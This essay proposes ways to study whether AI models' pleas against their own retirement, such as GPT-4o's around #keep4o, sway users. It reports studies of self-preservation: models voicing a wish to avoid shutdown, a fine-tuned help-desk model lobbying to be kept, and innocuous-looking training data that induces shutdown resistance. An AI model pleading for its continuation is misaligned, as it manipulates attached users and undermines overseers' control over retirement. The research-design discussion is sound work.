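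According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more preference training expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown when they answered questionnaires. The paper warns that such answers in its own tests don't show that a model has a motive. But a model's plea can sway a user even if the model has no motive.

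de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, offer a method that developers could copy. They trained a small model on replies that treat its continued operation as worth protecting, then ran it through 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement. In each one, a second model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a third scored it from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. In one scenario, the trained model was a university help-desk assistant during a change of system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and it kept recommending that the university keep it available. It scored 8.

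They also found that later, harmless training could erase a different behaviour they had trained into a model. A tendency to plead might likewise come and go between updates, so testing only the last version could miss it.

Reading the training data would be a poor substitute for testing the versions. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. The eight behaviours they produced include resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these sets predicted the resulting behaviour correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

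If a model pleads in 1% of conversations about its retirement, a developer needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one plea. To show reliably that an update had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, the developer would need roughly 2,300 conversations with each version.

### After the model has gone

Wu found that posting under #keep4o stayed high for a while after the final retirement and then gradually fell. The decline is hard to interpret because all three views predict one.

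How quickly the protest declines is only a little more useful. A protest might last for years because pleas changed what people believe about AI, or because people hope for a reversal, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues described.

Researchers would also need to know how quickly an ordinary backlash fades. They could estimate this from the Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected, because the posts cover many model releases. But they would first have to subtract the long-term rise in negative posts about OpenAI.

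A decline in protest is much more informative if researchers know what each person experienced before the retirement, because they can then compare how long people kept protesting after a plea and after a neutral notice. That requires recruiting people before the model is retired, which nobody did for GPT-4o.

### Access, privacy and consent

Only OpenAI can run the most direct tests of what happened. It has the conversation logs, the cancellation records and, if Caswell is right that companies rarely delete old models, the successive versions of GPT-4o.

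Privacy is an obstacle because these conversations include intimate material, but OpenAI wouldn't need anybody to read them. In 2025, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional use. OpenAI could count pleas the same way and publish only totals. Wu did this even with public posts, leaving out usernames, links and quotations. Outsiders would have to trust OpenAI's count, and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but an independent researcher could check a sample of the conversations with the users' consent.

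A new trial of pleas would raise harder ethical questions because it would deliberately upset people who are attached to a model. Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user, but many people objected in 2014 when researchers revealed that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread. A careful trial could follow the example of Kirk and colleagues, who had approval from an ethics committee, obtained informed consent and monitored participants throughout. Researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards that the plea was staged. They should exclude people in crisis, which would make the trial safer but would probably lead it to underestimate the effect on the most vulnerable users.

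OpenAI could avoid most of this by removing pleas instead of adding them. Half the users, chosen at random, would get the model as it normally behaves. The other half would get the model with standing instructions to discuss its retirement calmly and not to express fear. Nobody would get a more upsetting reply than usual, and the difference in protest between the two groups would measure the effect of the model's ordinary replies. OpenAI may have come close to this in 2026. Campaigners allege that it told GPT-4o to describe the transition positively. If it did, giving that instruction to only a random half of users would have produced very strong evidence on this question.

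ChatGPT lets users download their conversations, so outside researchers could ask people to donate the ones that mention the retirement. In 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues published WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had shared in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Donors would not be typical users, though, and campaigners might hold back any chat that made them look steered.

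Until the API shutdown on 14 January 2027, outsiders can also test the two remaining versions of GPT-4o. The scripts from *Empathy Is Not What Changed* are public, and a researcher could add conversations in which the user learns that the model is being retired. A researcher could also have a model play the user, as De Freitas and colleagues did to study how companion apps respond to goodbyes. A low rate of pleading in these versions wouldn't show that the later version subscribers used also rarely pleaded.

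Researchers could also study the retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. They could recruit subscribers before then, record how attached they are to the model and what they have read in its replies about its retirement, and follow them for several months.

The API deadline matters less for trials, because a trial of pleas needs GPT-4o's replies, not the running model. If researchers collect and publish several thousand of its answers to users who mention the retirement, others could show those answers to volunteers long after the model is gone.
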